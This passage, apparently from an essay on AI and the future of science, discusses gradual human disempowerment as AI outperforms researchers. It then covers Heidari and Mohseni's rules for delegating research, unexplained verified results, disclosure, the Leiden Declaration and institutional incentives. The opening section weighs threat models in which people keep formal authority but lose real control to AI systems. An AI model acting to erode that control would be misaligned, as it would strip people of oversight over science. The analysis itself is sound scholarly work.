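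People might not feel that anything had gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which they prosper but have less and less control. They compare the relative kind to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better means of expression than ever but little influence on the states around them. Chiang's scientists are also relatively disempowered, since they have food, journals and interesting work but no say in what metahumans investigate.

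Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out politics. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. The protests over AlphaFold 3 and the Fields medallists' statement partly support his objection.

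However, one of Jedlička's own examples weakens his argument. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. In the same way, if enough students believe that human research has no future, they will choose other careers and make that belief true. The protesters also did work that still mattered to the companies and universities they were addressing. Scientists with no such work to withhold would have to rely on persuasion and votes.

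Most people have never had much say in what scientists study, and what scientists want to study is not always what the public needs. If patients could commission research directly from an AI system, human influence over science might grow even as scientists' own influence shrank. That would depend on who had access. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that large AI programmes will let their owners set the agenda, and cites the American government's Genesis Mission, which leaves out climate science. Research on other questions would still be allowed, but it would be slower, less visible and harder to fund. Power would then pass from many scientists to a few officials and companies, a different danger from losing it to machines that could arrive much sooner.

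The philosopher Alessandra Buccella (2026) argues that full automation would defeat itself. On this view, science has authority only because it grows out of shared human goals and experiences, so a fully automated version would be a "caricature". That may be a good reason to value human science, but it would not stop a government from funding automated science if it produced better drugs.

The claim that the loss would be irreversible is the weakest part of the argument when applied to science. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence, but adds that dependence need not lead to this, and that disempowerment is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of recovering. Science leaves behind textbooks, instruments and data. Chiang's editor has a point, since people no smarter than his readers built all of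 it the first time. With the books to guide them, their descendants could probably rebuild the science of 2026 in a few generations. Catching up with decades of later AI research would be harder, and if their medicine and food supply relied on that research, they might not have a few generations in which to do it.

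## Proposed rules for research when AI is the better researcher

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), computer scientist Hoda Heidari and philosopher Aydin Mohseni, both at Carnegie Mellon University, imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly. Unlike Chiang's metahumans, who published their findings, the oracle gives no reasons for its answers. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, a machine-checkable proof of an old conjecture or the shape of a protein nobody has seen. Heidari and Mohseni think people should use such answers. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works or continue the research if the oracle disappeared, and people would still have to decide what to ask it.

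Most guidance on AI in research is about honesty or relies on faults that better models may not have. Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science, but they do not assume that it shares human values. If their case for human-led research holds under those assumptions, it will still hold as models improve.

### A two-part test for delegating research

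They hold that one indispensable aim of science is "durable, collective human understanding of the world", pursued for human ends. It is collective because no single person has to grasp everything, as in Hardwig's physics experiment, but people must hold all the parts between them. It is durable if each generation teaches the next to understand the science, which takes more than an archive of results. Understanding has three parts:

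- comprehension, meaning that people can explain a claim, its assumptions, the methods behind it and its limits;
- critical assessment, meaning that they can challenge the claim and reject it if it fails;
- capability retention, meaning that the community can go on doing the work without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

Heidari and Mohseni expect heavy reliance on AI to damage the last two most. A chemist who has read a clear account of an AI's synthesis may be able to explain it to her students, yet miss a step that would not work or be unable to plan another synthesis herself.

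They derive a two-part test from this aim. The first part, human understanding, lets a scientist hand a task to AI only if her research community can still explain, defend and challenge the results without the AI's help, and will keep the skills to do so. The second part, human direction, leaves judgements about which questions matter and what findings mean to people who are accountable for them. Researchers are accountable for hypotheses, methods and interpretations, while public institutions and the communities that research affects decide its goals and uses.

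How much of a task AI may do depends on which parts of the work give the researcher understanding. AI can screen thousands of papers for a review, because the researcher learns mainly from putting the findings together. It cannot replace an ethnographer, whose method is her relationship with the people she studies. This test lets researchers delegate the most in validation, such as rerunning an analysis or tracing every quotation to its interview. Researchers should interpret their own results, preferably before they see the AI's interpretation. Until senior colleagues judge them competent, beginners should do skill-building work without AI. The trials with programmers and school students support this rule.

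Heidari and Mohseni offer these as defaults that each field can adapt. An individual would find the test hard to apply because it concerns what a whole community will be able to do in the future. A chemist who delegates one analysis does no visible harm to her field, but if every chemist does the same for 20 years, the skill may disappear. A department or funder is better placed to notice the decline.

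The paper is a test case for its own standard. Heidari discloses that she wrote the thesis, the outline and the first draft without AI, but that she adopted the wording of the two-part test from Claude's suggestions with minor changes. Claude also identified four of the main objections and drafted several sections from points the authors supplied. A reader could not have worked out any of this from the text. Under the paper's standard, this use of AI is acceptable if the authors can defend the argument without Claude.

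### A checked proof that nobody can explain

A community will sometimes have results that it has verified but does not yet understand. Heidari and Mohseni propose four rules for these:

- **Labelling.** Authors who report an AI-found result state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence.** Authors whose argument relies on an unexplained finding state that too.
- **Building understanding.** Funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and institutions give credit for it.
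- **Priority.** This work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, findings that many others depend on, and findings that bear on what people want from science.

Suppose an AI system proves a theorem about prime numbers. Lean's kernel accepts the proof, and specialists confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but nobody can explain why the theorem is true. The theorem is a verified finding, and mathematicians may use it as long as they say that it is unexplained. To call it understood, they would have to identify its main ideas, criticise them, reproduce the argument without the machine and extend its methods to new problems. The Riemann proof was at first verified but unexplained, and was partly understood within two weeks.

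Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, even for users who may be content with a verified theorem, because people who lack the understanding cannot work out what they need to know. For example, an engineer who asks whether a fluid can blow up might receive a correct proof about an outside force that no machine of his could produce.

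The test is also hard to apply because a mathematician has to decide whether to delegate before the proof exists, when she cannot know if anyone will understand it. Taken literally, the test would have ruled out much of the search that led to the Riemann proof. Heidari and Mohseni avoid this by saying their framework governs what enters the scientific record *as understood*. In practice, the labels therefore matter more than the test, which mostly identifies what people still have to repair.

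The dependence rule needs a limit. If a tenth of a field's findings are unexplained and each paper relies on five earlier findings chosen at random, about 41% of papers rely directly on an unexplained one. If each of those five relies on five more, the share that relies on an unexplained finding directly or indirectly rises to about 96%, and a warning on nearly every paper would be of little use. Authors could declare only direct reliance and let software trace the rest. This would be easy in Lean, where a program can list every theorem that a proof uses.

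### A drug that works for unknown reasons

Suppose an AI system designs a drug, and patients who take it in randomised trials do much better than those who do not, but nobody knows how it works. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors prescribe it immediately, labelled as verified but not understood. They point out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation and still use lithium without one. Under the half of the test that covers direction, people would still decide which diseases deserve a research programme and which side effects are acceptable.

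The priority rule would put this drug well ahead of an unexplained theorem that nobody uses. A sound proof does not become less reliable when more people use it, but a drug's rare side effects may appear only after its trials. If 3,000 patients take the drug in trials and none suffers a particular serious side effect, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million patients. A pharmacologist who knew what the drug does in the body might predict who is at risk before those cases occur.

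If the AI system disappeared, chemists with the formula could keep making the drug, but they might not be able to redesign it for patients who stopped responding. Capability retention is meant to prevent this kind of loss.

### Would slower research cost lives?

If AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, insisting that people lead the research would let patients die. Heidari and Mohseni answer that their rules do not delay the use of working treatments. They also argue that a society that uses what it cannot explain loses some of its ability to foresee and correct the consequences. But they concede that money spent explaining old results cannot be spent finding new ones.

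Explanation could delay treatments considerably. If a programme spends a fifth of its budget on explanation and finds treatments in proportion to the rest, ten years' worth of discoveries takes twelve and a half. Human researchers would recover some of this time, because knowing how one drug works helps them find the next. But Heidari and Mohseni assume that the AI can find the next drug without anyone's help, so this benefit mostly disappears. They can still defend the expense as protection against errors and the loss of the system, but patients who are ill now would wait longer for treatments.

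For extreme cases, the proposed rules include an urgent-need track, on which AI may do the investigation and interpretation while the work of understanding is postponed. The track has four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional, the affected public or its legitimate representatives must decide democratically to use it, the decision must be disclosed, and the results must have priority for later explanation. Humans direct the research throughout.

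Outsiders could check whether a vote took place and whether money for explanation followed, but it would be much harder to check whether a case was "exceptional". Cancer kills about ten million people a year, and its patients could reasonably claim the exception. If most of medicine qualified, the exception would become the normal procedure in the field where an unexplained failure could hurt the most people. A legislature could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency and giving each suspension an end date. Having the definition ready would also save time in a pandemic.

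### Why must the understanding be human?

Scientists have always relied on experts whose work they could not follow, and Ortmann sees no new problem in relying on a well-tested AI system. Heidari and Mohseni reply that when a physicist relies on an engineer, the understanding still exists in a person whom others can question and hold responsible. They grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but want science to provide understanding too.

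This answers Ortmann only if one accepts that aim. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives it less weight. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, and that no individual can absorb all of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof runs to thousands of pages written over decades.

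Heidari and Mohseni consider a similar objection, that science loses understanding all the time; for example, few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. They answer that when one group gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers or specialists. Earlier tools also left people to judge the results, whereas AI can take over the judging.

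Nguyen's example supports them better than it supports him. A small group of specialists has spent decades writing a shorter, complete proof of the classification, partly because they feared that the knowledge would die with the people who had it. Mathematicians evidently did not regard this understanding as a luxury. But the example also reveals a gap in the proposal, which does not specify how many people must understand a finding. If only three elderly experts can explain it, the community passes the test today but may fail it in ten years.

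Heidari and Mohseni say that even if AI systems counted as members of the community, the systems' understanding would not let people explain, predict and contest claims about the world they live in. This is partly true by definition, because Heidari and Mohseni have already made human understanding the aim. Their better argument is that people need a check on the systems' reliability and purposes that does not come wholly from the systems. They admit that this argument would weaken if someone solved alignment and could prove it. They would then have to rely more on the claims that understanding is valuable in itself and that people should govern themselves.

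### An AI that knows what people want

A sufficiently capable system might also choose research questions better than people do. Scientists and funders now make most of these choices with little input from those affected, and an AI that knew everyone's values could be fairer. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI proposals but compare choosing research questions to an election. Even if a machine could predict the winner with certainty, its prediction would not replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

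The comparison is convincing for large decisions, such as how much to spend on dementia, but less so for the thousands of small choices that make up research. Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can delegate many of those choices. For the rest, they want a named person to endorse each question for reasons she can state and to have real authority to reject the AI's proposals.

It is harder to check whether the named person exercised judgement than to check the name. Suppose a laboratory head approves all 500 of her AI partner's proposals in a year. She may be approving them without thought, but if the system is the better researcher, someone who weighed every proposal carefully might also approve nearly all of them. Her approval rate cannot show which she is doing, so a funder would have to pick a few decisions and ask her to explain them. Leonel, Du and Eyal (2026) make the same distinction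 between people who are present and people who are meaningfully engaged in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*.

### What mathematicians agreed in Leiden

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* appeared on 2 June 2026, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. A working group of 16 wrote it, including Bartosz Naskręcki, who later prepared one of the readable versions of the Riemann proof. More than 150 professors backed it at first, according to Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). By November the declaration's *Signatories* page listed 4,440 names.

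The declaration describes values its authors want to preserve. A proof should give certainty and explain why its conclusion is true. Particular authors should take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. Nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand an argument, and mathematicians should set the direction of their own research. The authors worry especially about students and people early in their careers.

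It makes recommendations to individuals, institutions, governments and industry. It urges mathematicians to consider the ethical consequences of their research and, if necessary, withdraw from harmful work, and it warns governments not to believe the hype about AI's mathematical abilities. Kuppusamy Ravindran, a signatory who uses AI in his own research, sums up its terms as disclosure, real review of AI-assisted work and credit to the people whose work a model builds on. He says he has seen a machine's argument pass a line-by-line check and still prove the wrong statement.

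Some of the declaration's concerns, such as plausible but faulty proofs, may shrink as AI improves. Heidari and Mohseni's argument is stronger on this point because it assumes those improvements. The declaration addresses companies and governments more fully, and many more people have agreed to it. The Fields medallists' statement in September drew even more signatures, but Tao (2026) regretted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that there had not been time to consult other mathematicians as widely as the Leiden group had.

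People sign both documents publicly, but outsiders mostly can't check whether they keep to them, since nobody can tell whether a mathematician turned down harmful work. Companies' openness is easier to judge. Sloman (2026), in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, reports that Jim Portegies, one of the Leiden authors, objects to companies keeping details private. Google DeepMind published the methods of AlphaProof, its theorem-proving system, more than a year after announcing what it could do.

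### What disclosure does not reveal

Many journals already require authors to disclose their use of AI, but hardly any authors do. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, cites a study by He and Bu in which about 70% of journals had policies on AI, but only about 0.1% of papers published since 2023 contained a disclosure. The rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025. Statistical signs in the texts suggested that far more authors were using AI.

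Authors may have reason not to disclose that they used AI. In an experiment with 402 Americans who were not researchers, participants found it less acceptable for a scientist to delegate research to a language model than to a doctoral student, and they had less trust in a scientist who delegated to the model. Editors might react differently. Software that is supposed to detect AI text doesn't solve the problem, because it can mislabel the work of people who write in a second language.

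Mirończuk's main argument would apply even if every author reported their AI use truthfully. Two biologists might both state that they used AI to find references. One reads each paper, judges it and searches for others, while the other lets the AI's list determine which evidence counts. Their statements are identical, although only the first biologist judged the evidence. Mirończuk calls the first biologist's use routine delegation and the second's cognitive delegation, in which the output shapes the substance of a claim. He accepts cognitive delegation if the author evaluates the output properly and keeps what he calls authorial warrant, the ability to understand, justify and defend the claims in their own contribution.

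He suggests questioning authors live, without AI, about their evidence, assumptions and choice of methods. Heidari and Mohseni also prefer to test understanding in examinations, talks and replies to reviewers, because nobody can see whether a researcher formed her interpretation before consulting an AI. Mirończuk warns that no study has yet shown live questioning to be an effective or fair test of warrant, and that a single exchange may miss the problem.

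A journal could not interview everyone, but it could pick one paper in 20 at random and question its authors. Someone who could not defend any of her ten papers would then have a 40% chance of at least one interview. That might be enough to make a false claim of understanding risky.

An author who can defend her claim meets Mirończuk's requirement, but if she is the last person in her field who can, Heidari and Mohseni's concern remains. Individual interviews would not reveal this, so someone also has to track how many people can do the work.

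### Changing what institutions reward

Heidari and Mohseni do not expect individual scientists to follow these rules if universities keep rewarding speed and volume. They want universities to judge mentors by what their former students achieve independently, because AI makes it easy to produce more joint papers. They also want doctoral students to defend their methods aloud, carry out analyses in front of examiners and criticise papers they have not seen before. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Terence Tao and other mathematicians also want stronger oral defences.

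Hiring committees would read a few works of the candidate's choice instead of counting publications, and give more credit for textbooks and reviews. Journals would limit how many papers each author may submit, so human referees could keep up. Grant applicants would explain which parts of a project AI would do and how the team would retain its understanding. Funders would spread their money over a wide range of questions, because scientists who use AI may otherwise concentrate on the same ones.

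Finally, Heidari and Mohseni support open or publicly governed models, so that the questions that are easy to study do not depend on a few companies' design choices. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor, in *Responsible AI for Research*, explain why such models would be expensive. Even in rich countries, often only the most powerful companies and a handful of prestigious institutions have the computing power to develop large models. A public model might therefore be weaker than the best private one, but it would still be useful to a laboratory that lost access to the private model or wanted a second opinion from a system with a different owner.

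These safeguards address different failures, and some are much easier to check than others:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Can anyone check compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for verified and understood findings | People mistake a correct result for one they understand | Yes, by asking those who claim to understand it |
| Statements of reliance on unexplained findings | Unexplained results spread unnoticed | Automatically in Lean, with difficulty elsewhere |
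| Money and priority for explanation | The backlog of unexplained results grows | Yes, from budgets and grants |
| A named person for each question and conclusion | Nobody answers for the AI's choices | The name is easy to check, the judgement much less so |
| Oral and practical examinations | Students never acquire the skills | Yes, while competent examiners remain |
| Limits on submissions | Referees cannot keep up | Mostly, though authors could submit under colleagues' names |
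| A varied range of funded questions | Research narrows | Yes, from the list of grants |
| Open or publicly governed models | Companies steer research or withdraw access | Yes, if the terms and decisions are public |
| Disclosure of AI use | Readers do not know how authors produced a paper | Rarely |

### When a rival delegates everything

Two biologists apply for the same post. One has published 12 papers by delegating all her research to AI, and the other has published four and can defend every step of them. A committee that counts papers will choose the first, and younger biologists will learn from her success to delegate their own research. If the committee instead reads three papers and questions both candidates, it will probably choose the second.

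Universities can make this change without any company's agreement. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply to the medallists appeared alongside Nguyen's, criticises the medallists for overlooking this. He finds it strange that institutions spent decades rewarding output and now blame machines for producing it efficiently. But a university cannot easily act alone, because its young researchers will later apply to places that still count papers, so the large funders would have to make the change together.

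Heidari and Mohseni admit that AI companies are not bound by the scientific community's norms in the same way, and that following their recommendations would be "helpful but *not sufficient*". Michael Harris, a Columbia mathematician and one of the Leiden authors, told AFP that the main laboratories are in "a competition to the death" for investment. Researchers who work more slowly already feel the effects. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* describes how a young mathematician, Stadlmann, published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and several AI companies announced numerically stronger results within days.

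Governments compete as well. On 11 October China launched an alliance of eight institutions to develop AI for mathematics. The alliance hopes to recruit more than 1,000 scientists. At the launch, the Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau said China was falling behind the United States in applying AI to frontier science, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. A country that believes it is falling behind is unlikely to slow its research so its scientists can keep up with AI, unless it expects its rivals to do the same.

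Companies would probably accept the labels first, because marking a proof "verified, not understood" costs almost nothing, while paying people to explain it costs much more. Mathematicians have some influence, because a company that wants credit for a famous theorem needs experts to recognise the result. Journals and prize committees could withhold full credit until people can follow the argument. The Clay Institute already comes close to this by requiring publication and general acceptance.

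Biologists have less influence over a company that sells drugs, because patients will pay for a cure whether or not anyone can explain it. Drug regulators, who have more influence, already require some companies to keep studying a medicine after it goes on sale, and they could make research into how it works a condition of approval. In countries that imposed this condition, a company that had delegated everything to AI would have to pay for people to understand its drug.
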